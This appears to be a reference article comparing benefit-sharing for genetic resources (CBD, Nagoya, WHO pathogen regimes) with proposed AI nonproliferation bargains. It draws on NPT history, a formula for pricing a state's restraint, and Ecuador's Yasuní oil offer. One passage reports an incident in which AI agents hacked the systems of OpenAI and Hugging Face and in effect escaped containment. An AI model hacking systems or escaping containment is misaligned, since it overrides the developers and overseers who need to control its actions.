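# Where the genetic-resources benefit-sharing analogy breaks down for AI bargains

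## Access and benefit-sharing, and the bargain proposed for AI

Access and benefit-sharing (ABS) is a set of rules under which a country lets others use its genetic resources, such as plants, microbes and animal tissue, in return for a share of what they make from them. Governments wrote the basic rule into a treaty in 1992. They have since extended it to influenza viruses, to gene sequences in databases and, though not yet in practice, to other pathogens that could start a pandemic. An AI nonproliferation bargain, which does not yet exist, would have states give up certain AI capabilities, usually those that could help someone cause mass harm, in return for benefits. ABS negotiators have argued for three decades over how a few technologically strong countries, and the companies in them, come to owe something to everybody else, and what makes them meet that obligation. People who propose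 an AI bargain often speak of "benefit sharing", and they face the same questions.

### The rule for genetic resources

Before 1992, collectors carried seeds, soil samples and medicinal plants across borders, mostly without paying anyone. In 1983, member states of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization described plant genetic resources as a heritage of mankind that should be available without restriction. Countries rich in species came to see this as a bad deal, since a foreign company could collect a plant, patent a drug developed from it, and sell the drug back to them.

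The Convention on Biological Diversity, opened for signature in 1992, reversed the custom. Under it, states have sovereign rights over their natural resources, so each national government decides who may use the genetic resources on its territory. An outsider needs the government's prior informed consent, which is permission given in advance by an authority that knows what the applicant plans to do. The two sides then negotiate mutually agreed terms, in practice a contract, which set out what the applicant may do with the material and what the country gets in return.

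Suppose a Swiss drug company wants to screen soil bacteria from Kenya. Kenya is the provider, the country that supplies the genetic resource, and the company is the user. The company applies to the Kenyan authority, describes its research, obtains a permit and signs a contract. Under the contract it might pay a fee on collection, train Kenyan scientists, share its results, and pay a royalty if one of the bacteria ever yields a drug. Each of these benefits has a payment trigger, the event that makes it due. The fee is due when the sample is handed over, and the royalty is due when the drug is sold. The choice of trigger matters because most samples never lead to a product, so a provider that relies on royalties alone may wait for years and get nothing.

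Sequencing has made the arrangement easier to bypass. Once a laboratory has posted the bacterium's genome in a public database, a researcher elsewhere can use the sequence without handling the sample, asking Kenya's permission or signing an agreement. Negotiators call genetic sequence data and related data digital sequence information (DSI), though they have never agreed on an exact definition. For years they also disagreed about whether users of DSI owed providers anything.

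Four ABS regimes matter for the comparison with AI. The Convention on Biological Diversity covers genetic resources in general. Nearly every state belongs to it, but the United States signed and never ratified it. Its parties added the Nagoya Protocol in 2010 to strengthen the rule. The protocol took effect in 2014 and requires governments to check that companies and laboratories in their own territory obtained consent and agreed terms in the provider country.

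The World Health Organization's member states adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework in 2011. It covers influenza viruses that could start a human pandemic. Countries send virus samples to a network of laboratories that the WHO coordinates. Manufacturers that receive viruses from the network sign standard contracts, so a country does not negotiate over its own sample. In these contracts, manufacturers commit to benefits such as a share of their vaccine output during a pandemic. Manufacturers that use the network also pay the WHO an annual contribution.

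The Cali Fund is the Convention's response to DSI. Parties settled its terms in Cali, Colombia, in 2024 and launched it in February 2025. Under those terms, large companies in sectors that profit from sequence data, such as pharmaceuticals, cosmetics and plant breeding, should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into it, regardless of which sequences they use. Payment is voluntary, and companies paid very little in the first months.

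WHO member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025. Under its planned system, countries would quickly share dangerous pathogens and their sequences, and participating manufacturers would set aside a fifth of their real-time production of vaccines, treatments and tests for the WHO during a pandemic, donating at least half of that share. Governments have not finished the annex on pathogens that will set out the working details, and the agreement cannot open for signature until they do.

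In all four regimes a benefit falls due because somebody used something, or at least belongs to an industry that does.

### Capabilities that some want to contain

The case for a bargain over AI begins with harm that crosses borders. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) list cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons among the risks of advanced systems, and note that one country's actions can seriously affect others. A general-purpose model that helps a chemist plan a synthesis may also help a poisoner. Training such a model takes a great deal of compute (processing power), but if its developer releases it as an open-weight model, anyone with an internet connection can download its trained parameters.

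Recent events have made the worry less abstract. In an opinion column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) describes how the heads of leading AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, called in September 2026 for slower frontier development. He attributes the shift to an incident in which AI agents hacked the systems of OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face and in effect escaped containment, to evidence that people had tried to use Anthropic's Claude for bioweapons research, and to growing public anxiety. The companies may also have had commercial reasons. Mahmood warns that the voluntary safety accord AI companies signed with the White House at the end of that month may be little more than cover for laboratories that want to cut loss-making investment.

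States may need an inducement to join an AI safety agreement even when the danger it addresses threatens them too. Dennis and colleagues argue that all states may gain from common safety standards while each gains a little more by ignoring them. A state with a small AI sector may also fear that an agreement would stop its own industry from ever growing. The proposals therefore offer benefits to states on condition that they join the agreement and comply with it. In return, a state refrains from building or acquiring a capability that the agreement covers.

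### The proposals

Cullen O'Keefe, a researcher in AI law and governance, published an early version in 2024 under the title "Chips for Peace". He imagines a coalition of states, probably led by the United States, whose members regulate AI safety at home, share the benefits of safe AI widely, and act together to keep high-risk capabilities from spreading to outsiders. The shared benefits are meant to compensate members for the burden of regulation. O'Keefe uses the language of nonproliferation, but he asks much less of members than giving up their AI programmes. They could go on building AI, even very capable AI, as long as they followed the coalition's safety rules.

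Haydn Belfield, another AI governance researcher, makes the inducement more concrete in a 2025 paper on four possible institutions for frontier AI. An international AI agency would certify each country's regulation of its most advanced models, and under a Secure Chips Agreement, states without that certificate could not import advanced AI chips. One can describe this as a benefit for states that join or a penalty for states that do not, depending on whether one thinks countries were entitled to buy the chips in the first place. ABS lawyers would recognise this question, because users thought of free access as normal before 1992 and providers thought of it as theft afterwards.

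Dennis and colleagues sort the reasons for sharing AI's benefits internationally, rather than proposing a single scheme, and find that most have nothing to do with restraint. Some advocates want to speed up growth in poorer countries or cushion workers whose jobs AI takes over. Others want countries to be able to develop and regulate technology on their own terms. The bargain falls under the remaining motive, geopolitics. Frontier states are those that host the developers of the most capable models, chiefly the United States and China. They might use benefits as a tool of foreign policy to draw others into safety agreements, strengthen collective security (for example by giving other countries AI for cyber defence), or win diplomatic support against a rival.

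Frontier states might also share AI benefits to calm a race, which is the closest the GovAI report comes to payment for restraint. If a frontier state credibly promised part of its AI income and useful technology to states behind it, those states might do better to cut their own AI investment and enjoy the shared benefits than to gamble on a race they would probably lose. That argument depends heavily on the promise being credible. Dennis and colleagues also cite formal models of AI competition in which sharing technology can have the opposite effect, because it can improve a lagging state's chance of winning and so tempt it into a race it would otherwise have skipped.

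In December 2025 a group led from Oxford defined benefit-sharing as fair distribution of AI's opportunities and gains, and fair access to them, "under conditions of safety" (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues 2025, *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*). Their framework has three pillars: redistribution of economic gains, transfer of technology together with training and institution-building, and nonproliferation of dangerous capabilities. It is designed with poorer countries in mind and sets out what they would need in place before they could use the benefits. The framework combines development and security aims, which Dennis and colleagues keep separate. Combining them may help in a negotiation where the parties want different things, but it raises the harder question of whether a country that fails on nonproliferation should lose the help it receives under the other two pillars.

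Some plans for AI restraint offer states no inducement to join. In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that studies catastrophic risk from AI, published a draft international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. The United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the scale of AI training, bans some lines of research, and tracks AI chips to verify both. According to the summary, members would keep access to current, safe AI applications, but it includes no fund, transfer of chips or share of profits. States would benefit mainly because the other members hold back too, as in an arms control treaty between rivals. Unlike ABS, the draft shows that states could in principle exchange restraint for restraint. Proposals that add money or technology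 are aimed at states whose restraint the leading states want, but who have less to gain from holding the leaders back.

### What a frontier state could share

Dennis and colleagues classify shareable benefits by the stage of AI production they come from. A frontier state or its companies could share development resources (data, compute, skilled people, and information about how to train models). They could share access to finished systems through ordinary applications, open-source models, or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. Or they could share money from company profits or tax revenue through cash transfers, equity in AI companies, or a global development fund.

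| What is shared | Examples | What it means for restraint |
|---|---|---|
| Development resources | compute, data, skilled people, training methods | can help the recipient build the capability it gave up |
| Access to systems | applications, APIs, open-source models | depends on whether the supplier can monitor use and withdraw access |
| Money | cash, equity, a global fund | does not transfer a capability, but can pay for one |

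As the right-hand column shows, the most attractive inducement in an AI bargain may also give a state the means to break its promise. A state that receives a large supply of chips for promising not to train a dangerous model could use them to train one. ABS negotiators rarely have to worry about this. When a drug company pays Kenya a royalty, the payment does not help Kenya do anything the company wanted to prevent. Dennis and colleagues list increased risk among the main difficulties of benefit-sharing, because wider access can spread dangerous capabilities.

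Access through an API is safer for the supplier, who can watch how customers use the model and cut them off, but this control is a drawback for the recipient. Dennis and colleagues warn that frontier states could go back on their commitments and leave a country that had planned around them more exposed than before. They also note that strict conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models or a duty to use the supplier's cloud service, could stop a country from building any capacity of its own. They count the possible use of benefits for coercion as a difficulty, but add that someone with geopolitical aims may see it as an advantage. Better drafting will not remove this tension, because an AI nonproliferation bargain needs conditions to work at all.

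### Precedents, and the state of the talks

Most of these proposals draw on nuclear history. O'Keefe's title reworks "Atoms for Peace", the 1950s American programme that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries while trying to limit the spread of weapons. Belfield describes his AI agency as a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities, and his chip agreement as a counterpart to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Dennis and colleagues also use Atoms for Peace to argue that states could make AI benefits conditional on safety commitments. On narrower points, they cite American sharing of satellite-tracking data, even with China, as an example of cooperation under low trust, and technology transfer under the Kyoto Protocol on climate change as a warning about restrictive patent clauses. Adan and colleagues come closest to the language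 of ABS, since their "fair distribution" of gains resembles the "fair and equitable sharing" of the Convention on Biological Diversity. Despite the similar wording, nobody appears to have compared the ABS and AI bargains element by element, and the comparison made here is this reference's own.

Governments had not proposed a bargain of this kind by early December 2026. The United States and China were talking mainly about how to warn each other. After a summit in Washington in September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, though CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reported no major breakthroughs. A related dialogue covers the testing of models before release and, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), carries no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi met again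 in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side has explained how that pledge will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader understanding, which does not appear in Bessent's account. Days before the meeting, the United States had tightened China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which drew comment around 1 November, is an agreement between Trump and six AI companies rather than between states. They signed it on 29 September,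 and Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mahmood found nothing in it that legally compels the signatories to act. He also reports that some in Washington want to extend the American lead over China, by some estimates six to twelve months, to as much as two years before they negotiate limits with Beijing. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

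## What is exchanged: access in one bargain, restraint in the other

Suppose Kenya, whose soil bacteria the Swiss drug company wanted to screen, also signs an AI nonproliferation bargain. The United States offers it cheap access to American AI models and a yearly grant, on condition that Kenya neither trains a model above an agreed size nor acquires one from anyone else. The two deals look alike because both bring Kenya money or technology from a richer country, but in the first Kenya gives access to its bacteria, while in the second it agrees to go without large models of its own.

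### Two deals, step by step

In the ABS deal, Kenya has bacteria that the company cannot lawfully get without permission. Once Kenya hands over the samples, nearly all the duties fall on the company, which must keep to the contract, report what it finds and make the payments due. If one of the bacteria yields a drug, the company pays the royalty out of the drug's sales, so the use that creates the debt also produces the money to pay it.

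If the talks fail, Kenya keeps its bacteria, and the company does without them, finds a similar microbe in another country, or finds a sequence in a database. These are the parties' outside options, meaning what each gets if it refuses the deal. For ordinary genetic resources, neither is alarming.

In the AI deal, the United States supplies access and money, and Kenya agrees that no Kenyan model will exceed the limit while the agreement lasts. A company that uses Kenya's genetic resources owes nothing more after its last royalty payment, but in the AI deal Kenya must keep refraining and the United States must keep supplying the benefits. Restraint earns no revenue, so the money has to come from somewhere else, such as taxes or the profits of AI companies. If the talks fail, Kenya stays free to build the model, and everyone else has to live with the chance that it will.

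| | ABS | AI nonproliferation bargain |
|---|---|---|
| What the benefiting state gives | a genetic resource, or access to one | a promise of restraint |
| What it receives | a share of what users make from the resource | money, technology or access to AI systems |
| Who has duties afterwards | mainly the user, who must pay and report | the benefiting state, which must go on refraining, and the payer, which must go on paying |
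| If talks fail | the provider keeps the resource and the user looks elsewhere | the state stays free to build and others bear the risk |
| Ground of the claim | a recognised right over the resource | the agreement itself |

Pathogens are an intermediate case. If a country refuses to share a virus during an outbreak, laboratories elsewhere may lack the sample they need to design a vaccine, which could harm people everywhere, as failed talks on AI might. In the pooled regimes, what a party gives is also less closely tied to what it receives. Under the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, a manufacturer owes its contribution to the WHO, which distributes vaccines by risk and need, regardless of who sent the virus. But the manufacturer still owes something because it received a virus, whereas in the AI deal the United States has received nothing of the kind from Kenya.

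### A share that users owe, and a payment meant to persuade

Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, Kenya has the right to control the bacteria before any company applies for access. The contract settles how much the company pays and when, but Kenya's right does not depend on it. A company that takes samples out of the country without permission, which critics call biopiracy, wrongs Kenya even if the two never signed anything.

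Kenya has no such claim on American AI. It does not own the models or the data centres that run them, and the United States would break no rule if it never made an offer. Countries that supply inputs to AI, such as minerals, may have a better claim. Any payment to Kenya would be an inducement, offered because the United States wants something from it.

The difference affects who gets paid. A resource holder has a right to payment however weak it is, whereas a payer offers an inducement only where it expects to change someone's behaviour. A frontier state gains little by paying a country that could not build a dangerous model and was not going to try. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a policy paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, notes that only a handful of actors in the United States, China and Europe have the energy, compute, data, talent and capital to develop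 frontier models, so Kenya would probably not get the offer imagined above.

The difference also matters when one side breaks the deal. If the drug company stops paying, Kenya can sue on the contract, and it keeps its sovereign right over the next sample. If the United States stops paying, Kenya can complain of a broken promise and end its restraint, but ending it gives Kenya leverage only if it could build the model.

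The ABS right is less natural than this may suggest. Before the 1992 treaty, Kenya had little more claim on a Swiss drug than it has now on an American AI model. In principle, governments could agree in another treaty that every country has a right to a share of the gains from AI. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, give some reason to doubt that a declaration would be enough. They point out that the United Nations called for the exploration of outer space to benefit all humankind, but poorer countries have still not managed to build much on space technology.

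### Selling the freedom to build

One could reply that Kenya does own something in the AI deal, its freedom to train a large model. No treaty forbids this, so a state that promises not to do it gives up a liberty and may ask for something in return. People made the same argument about nuclear weapons. *Fighting Proliferation* describes the view that states without the bomb would be forgoing a "right" that might serve their security and should get something in exchange.

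Mexico's delegate, Jorge Castañeda, put the argument most strongly in September 1967, during the Geneva talks on what became the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). He said non-nuclear states were renouncing certain activities and experiments for all time, so it was only fair that they should receive, "as their authentic right", the scientific and technological benefits of whatever they renounced (Conference of the Committee on Disarmament 1967, *Final Verbatim Record*, 331st meeting). One example was nuclear explosions, which engineers at the time hoped to use for huge construction projects. Castañeda accepted that non-nuclear states would have to give up such explosions, because a peaceful nuclear device is still a bomb. In return, he wanted the nuclear powers to make the benefits available to them at a charge that excluded research and development costs.

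His claim covers only the benefits of the activity that a state gives up. Applied to AI, it would let a state that agrees not to train models above a certain size ask for access to what those models produce, such as a new vaccine, but not for a share of all AI profits. Most AI proposals do not tie the benefit so closely to what the state gives up.

The argument does show that a state can give something up by restraining itself, but that restraint is not much like a soil sample. A drug company can use the bacteria in the sample, whereas the United States has no use for Kenya's freedom to build a dangerous model and only wants Kenya not to exercise it. A drug company that fails to get what it needs in Kenya may find it in Uganda. But every state has the same freedom, so a frontier state has to persuade every country able to build the model, and a single refusal could undo much of what it gained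 from its other bargains.

It is also unclear whether a state may charge others for not endangering them. Economists face the same question with pollution. If a factory has the right to pollute a river, people downstream who pay it to stop are buying clean water, but if they already have a right to clean water, the factory is demanding money to stop doing wrong. Governments have not settled which description fits dangerous AI. The second seems better for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but it then fits the frontier states as well, and a government that keeps such a capability for itself is in a weak position to tell others that they never had any right to it.

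### Fairness, and states with nothing to trade

Another reply appeals to risk instead of ownership. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager 2022), which models technology races between a leader and a laggard, starts from the observation that new technologies often bring private benefits and widely spread risks. If American and Chinese developers expose Kenyans to new kinds of cyberattack, perhaps they owe Kenya something. This is a serious argument and might justify large transfers, but it does not justify an inducement, because the developers would owe the compensation whether or not Kenya refrained from anything. A driver cannot refuse to pay for an injury because the victim has since started speeding. If the United States owes Kenya the money, it cannot withhold the money to punish Kenya for training a model, so the money does not buy restraint.

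Access and benefit-sharing negotiators faced much the same problem over pandemics. By March 2021, rich countries, with about 16% of the world's people, had pre-ordered about 70% of that year's COVID-19 vaccine supply. When WHO member states began drafting what became the Pandemic Agreement, they made equity a central aim and relied heavily on exchanging pathogens for vaccines to achieve it.

Some international lawyers objected that this made equity depend on a trade. They thought a poor country's claim to vaccines should rest on need, whereas in an ABS transaction it rests on what the country has supplied. A country has nothing to offer if no new disease has appeared there, or if it lacks the laboratories to identify and sequence one. The transaction also sets the parties against each other, because each tries to give less and get more even though both want to stop the outbreak.

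The critics also saw a dilemma for the WHO. If it sent vaccines first to the countries that shared samples, it would favour those with good laboratories, which tend to be richer. If it distributed vaccines by need, a country would get the same vaccines whether or not it had shared samples, so the promise of vaccines would give it no reason to share. The critics therefore wanted governments to build a system that distributes vaccines by need, based on solidarity, and then arrange pathogen sharing separately.

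Exchanging benefits for restraint is even less fair to poorer countries than exchanging them for samples. New diseases often appear in poorer countries, which gives those countries samples that drug companies want. The ability to build a dangerous AI model is mostly found in wealthier countries. If benefits are given in return for restraint, they go to states with data centres, engineers and some prospect of building such a model. A state with moderate capability may even have a reason to start a programme so that it can collect benefits for stopping. If benefits are given according to need, the poorest countries gain, but the provider gets little restraint from the states that worry it.

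The critics' remedy does not help much here, because separating benefits from restraint would remove the inducement. States might still hold back because others did, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. A frontier state could also make only part of the package conditional. Only one of the three pillars in Adan and colleagues' framework concerns nonproliferation, and governments could fund the other two by need.

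Stauffacher argues for fairness on practical grounds, saying that most nations will reject binding rules if the countries that already have the technology seem to be keeping others from getting it. He cites a count of 118 countries, most in the Global South, that belong to none of the major AI governance initiatives. His plan pairs rules with access. The rules would cover only extreme risks, and only systems that both used more than about 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations in training and showed unusual capability. Other countries would get shared regional computing centres, openly available models that development banks help fund, and help adapting open models.

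Under that plan, most states would accept limits on systems they cannot build anyway. Their real contribution would be their consent, which makes the rules more legitimate and so harder for others to ignore. States without any AI capability can therefore bargain with their consent, and states without nuclear weapons bargained hard with theirs in the 1960s.

### How Article IV got into the nuclear treaty

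The NPT is the closest real example of exchanging benefits for restraint. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that the number of nuclear-armed states could grow greatly within a decade. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this, and jointly chaired an eighteen-nation committee in Geneva that worked on a treaty. Stafford and Trager recount that by the end of 1966 the two countries had agreed to prohibit the transfer of nuclear weapons technology to states that did not already have it. At that stage they were talking only about stopping the spread of weapons, and offered nothing in return to the states that would have to forgo them.

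Many of those states objected that the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China would keep their weapons while everyone else gave up the option. The superpowers could not ignore the complaint, because American intelligence had judged in 1958 that some of the objectors could develop nuclear weapons within ten years. These countries saw economic as well as military drawbacks in signing, and insisted that the treaty guarantee their access to peaceful nuclear technology.

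Hunt's *Into the Bargain* (2013), a history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty negotiations, dates the superpowers' common draft to 24 August 1967. The draft left out the article on inspections because the superpowers were still deadlocked over it. It did include an Article IV, which confirmed each state's right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and mentioned a right to take part in exchanges of information. Castañeda thanked the superpowers for deferring to the wishes of the non-nuclear states.

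Mexico wanted a matching duty. Its proposed text, reproduced in the State Department's *The Mexican Amendments*, gave states in a position to help a "duty to contribute" to the peaceful nuclear industries of others. Castañeda admitted that the obligation would be imperfect and that its practical significance would depend on the will of the nuclear powers, but he wanted to establish the principle. He also limited the duty to what each state was able to do, which he said included legal ability, since private owners held patents on much of the knowledge. A government that promised other countries a share of AI would face a similar difficulty, because private companies own most of the leading models.

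The superpowers conceded part of what was asked. In the final Article IV, all parties "undertake to facilitate" the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. States able to do so are to "co-operate in contributing" to peaceful uses elsewhere, but the article does not use the word "duty". According to the New Paradigms Forum's *Evaluating the NPT*, negotiators rejected proposals for specific sharing requirements and left unclear what the article called for. The UN General Assembly approved the treaty in June 1968.

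Mexico also bargained over its support for the NPT as a whole. Latin American states had recently agreed on a treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of their region, and Mexico wanted the nuclear powers to sign a protocol promising, among other things, not to use nuclear weapons against the treaty's members. Hunt describes how American officials urged President Johnson to sign the protocol because they reckoned that Mexico, the rest of Latin America and the states that followed their lead had a decisive share of the votes in the General Assembly. In *Informe del Representante de Mexico* (1968), Garcia Robles, Mexico's representative at the UN, advised his government not to sign the NPT that year unless the Soviet Union signed the protocol too. Mexico had already renounced nuclear weapons in the regional treaty, so it was offering its support rather than restraint.

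Brazil was harder to win over. Its foreign minister told the American ambassador in April 1968 that Brazil would not sign, because it could not hold back its nuclear development for 25 years while the nuclear powers went on building weapons. To get its signature, American officials promised to expand their nuclear aid to Brazil, including help with power and desalination. Brazil promised only not to campaign against the treaty, and it abstained in the final vote. A state that refuses to sell restraint keeps the option to build weapons. India, Israel and Pakistan also refused to sign and went on to develop nuclear weapons capabilities, as the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* records.

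### Was it really a trade?

Popular accounts describe the NPT as a grand bargain, in which most states gave up nuclear weapons in exchange for civilian technology and a promise of disarmament. Dane Swango rejected the technology half of this account in a 2014 article. According to reviewers in Gavin, Gheorghe and colleagues (2015), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Forum, No. 8*, he argued that the United States conceded very little with Article IV, because it was already sharing civilian technology where this suited its wider interests and continued to do so. States could receive this help without joining the treaty. The offer also appealed mainly to countries without nuclear technology, while the countries that worried the United States already had it.

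One of the reviewers, Jane Vaynman, reads Swango as accepting that the promise made the treaty more viable, even though few expected the nuclear powers to keep it. British records give Swango's view some support. *Selected Key Documents from UK State Papers* notes that negotiators paid little attention to Article IV compared with inspections and nuclear sharing within NATO. Gavin adds that the superpowers had other tools, including threatening sanctions and protecting allies with their own nuclear forces.

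Stafford and Trager answer that Swango focuses too much on what the United States meant to give and too little on what the other states demanded. They quote his own remark that non-aligned states and allies of the superpowers said they could not join a discriminatory system "unless they received something in exchange". They argue that, whatever Washington thought it was conceding, it could not have won support for the treaty without promising civilian help.

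They also draw on the political scientist Rebecca Davis Gibbons, who found in *Supply to Deny* (2019) that after India set off a nuclear explosion in 1974, most major suppliers made their assistance conditional on the recipient joining nonproliferation agreements. Her case studies of governments' decisions show that the offer of assistance helped persuade some of them to join.

This is a good answer to Swango's point about conditions, but it concerns a later period. In 1968 the United States promised to facilitate exchange without making its help conditional on membership. Suppliers added that condition after 1974, so the trade that people now read into the treaty comes in good part from what suppliers did years after it was signed. Swango's point about the wrong states is harder to answer. Stafford and Trager name Egypt and Ukraine as countries that civilian help seems to have influenced,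 and note that only nine of the roughly forty states able to build nuclear weapons have done so. They grant that alliances also contributed, and *Spreading Temptation*, for example, gives statistical evidence that peaceful nuclear aid helped weapons to spread.

After the Indian test, the main nuclear exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their rules. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), the non-aligned states have objected to it from the start, calling it an illegitimate cartel and arguing that its members restrict civilian trade more than the NPT allows. The suppliers regarded nuclear technology as an inducement they could withhold. The recipients claimed it as a right, much as Castañeda had, because they thought they had earned it by giving up the bomb. Stauffacher reports that many in the Global South still believe the nuclear powers never fully delivered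 on Article IV. He wants access to AI to be funded and to come early, which is more than Castañeda managed to get into the nuclear treaty.

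## Setting the price of restraint

American officials offered Brazil nuclear aid in 1968 but did not win its support for the nuclear treaty. They had no good way to work out how much would have been enough, because that depended on what Brazil expected to gain from a nuclear industry it had not yet built. Payments for genetic resources are easier to calculate. If Kenya's contract with the Swiss drug company sets a royalty of 2%, an accountant can multiply that rate by the drug's sales. The pooled regimes also take a fraction of something companies already record, such as profit or revenue for the Cali Fund and doses for the planned pandemic system.

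There are no sales from which to calculate a payment for restraint. The payer wants to offer enough to change the state's decision, but that amount depends on what the state would have done without an offer, which nobody can observe once the state has accepted.

### The smallest payment that would be enough

Suppose a state is deciding whether to build an AI capability that an agreement covers. Let p be the chance that its programme succeeds, V the value of success to that state, and C the cost of the programme. If the state goes ahead, it spends C whether or not the programme succeeds, so its average gain is pV − C. If that is negative, a state that cares only about average gains will not start. By refraining, such a state therefore gives up the larger of pV − C and zero.

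Refraining may also make the state safer. Let S be the value to it of any extra restraint that other states show because it has joined. The smallest sufficient payment, T, is

T = max(0, pV − C) − S

or zero if this comes out negative. S covers only the restraint that depends on the state's own signature. If the others would hold back anyway, the state enjoys the safety whether it signs or not, and the price does not fall.

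Suppose, using invented figures, that success would be worth $400 billion to the state, the programme costs $12 billion, and the chance of success is 5%. The expected value is 0.05 × 400 = $20 billion, which leaves $8 billion after costs, so the state needs at least $8 billion to give the programme up. If its signature also brings restraint from others that it values at $3 billion, $5 billion is enough. If it values that restraint at $8 billion or more, it should sign without payment, which is roughly what Scher and colleagues' draft agreement relies on.

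If another state faced the same costs and the same prize but had a 0.1% chance of success, its programme would have an expected value of $0.4 billion and cost $12 billion. It would have no reason to start, so the price of its restraint would be zero.

| Chance of success (p) | Expected value, $bn | Gain after cost, $bn | Smallest payment if S = 0, $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.4 | −11.6 | 0 |
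| 0.03 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 8 | 8 |
| 0.06 | 24 | 12 | 12 |

With these figures, only a state with more than a 3% chance of success (C divided by V) has any restraint to sell. Probably very few states qualify. Besides the United States and China, Dennis and colleagues name France, Canada and the United Arab Emirates as countries where companies were pursuing frontier capabilities in January 2025 and which might eventually join the leading group. A scheme that used the formula to set payments might therefore pay the Emirates billions and Kenya nothing.

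T is only a floor. The payer's ceiling depends on how much harm it expects from a successful programme. At a 5% chance of success, paying $8 billion makes sense for a single payer if success would cost it more than $160 billion. The parties would bargain between floor and ceiling, and a state that knows the payer is frightened will ask for much more than the floor. The formula also applies only to a government that can put a money value on the capability. A government that thinks its survival depends on the capability may not sell at any price.

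### Baseline, additionality, leakage and permanence

Economists who study payments for protecting forests or cutting emissions have met the same difficulty, and four of their terms are useful for AI.

The baseline is the forecast of what would have happened without the payment. Here it depends mainly on p, the chance that the programme succeeds. In the table, lowering p from 5% to 4% halves the payment, and raising it to 6% increases the payment by half. Nobody can estimate the prospects of an unbuilt AI programme to within a percentage point, and the people best placed to estimate them work for the government seeking the payment.

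Additionality means that a payment changes what the recipient does. Suppose a frontier state stops trying to estimate p, each country's chance of success, and offers every country the same $4 billion. Countries with less than a 3% chance accept, although they were never going to build. Countries above 4%, which are the most worrying, refuse because their programmes are worth more to them than the offer. The payment changes the behaviour only of countries between 3% and 4%.

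Leakage means the activity moves instead of stopping. A government might close its own programme, but its engineers might take jobs in a country outside the agreement, or one of its companies might rent computing power abroad and train the model there.

Permanence is a problem because a state that receives $8 billion on signing can spend it and start building the following year. Annual instalments reduce that risk, but the right amount will change over time. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that better algorithms and training data would keep improving AI even under a cap on computing power. If such improvements cut the cost of the programme in the example from $12 billion to $6 billion, the price of restraint rises from $8 billion to $14 billion without any action by the state.

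The formula also shows when a state would gain by starting a programme just to be paid for stopping it. C includes only money that the state has yet to spend, so if it has already spent $10 billion of the $12 billion, its minimum price rises from $8 billion to $18 billion. The increase only covers what the state has spent, so a payer that knew p and paid exactly the minimum would give nobody a reason to start. But a state could gain by bluffing. A country with a 0.1% chance of success might spend $1 billion on a showpiece data centre and some famous researchers, convince the payer that its chances are 5%, and collect at least $8 billion.

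### Ecuador's offer to leave its oil in the ground

In 2007 Ecuador's president, Rafael Correa, told the UN General Assembly that his country would leave 846 million barrels of oil under Yasuní National Park, in the Amazon, if others helped pay for it. The field, known as ITT after its three parts, held about a fifth of the country's reserves. Ecuador asked for $3.6 billion over thirteen years. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *The Yasuni-ITT Initiative in Ecuador* (2013) describes this sum as half the income the country would forgo.

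The baseline was much easier to estimate for Ecuador's oil than it would be for AI. Geologists had already found the oil, so the chance of success was close to 1, and the oil price gave a fair idea of the value. But the field's value rose from $7.2 billion when Correa made the offer to more than $10 billion a few years later, while the request stayed at $3.6 billion. Correa presented the request as a fair division of responsibility for the climate, and it was never an estimate of the smallest sum that would stop Ecuador from drilling.

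Ecuador did try to address the risk that a later government would drill. The UN Development Programme held the money in a trust fund, and anyone who gave $50,000 or more received a certificate for the same amount, redeemable if drilling went ahead. The certificates paid no interest, so at worst contributors would have lent Ecuador the money for free without saving the forest.

Many donors doubted Correa's commitment because Ecuador was expanding oil and mining in other parts of its Amazon, and sparing one field while opening others moves much of the damage elsewhere. Gudrun Kopp, of Germany's development ministry, feared a precedent "that could ultimately prove very costly", presumably because any country with oil under a forest could demand similar payments. Germany eventually promised about $47 million in technical aid, but kept it out of the trust fund.

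By 16 August 2013 contributors had committed $52.2 million to the fund and deposited $10.2 million, less than 0.3% of the target. Italy had promised $44 million and had paid less than $4 million. The fundraising campaign had cost about $7 million. Correa ended the offer that month. "We weren't asking for charity," he said in a televised speech (PBS, 2013). According to LINGO, a group that campaigns to leave fossil fuels unburned, companies have been extracting oil from the field since 2016.

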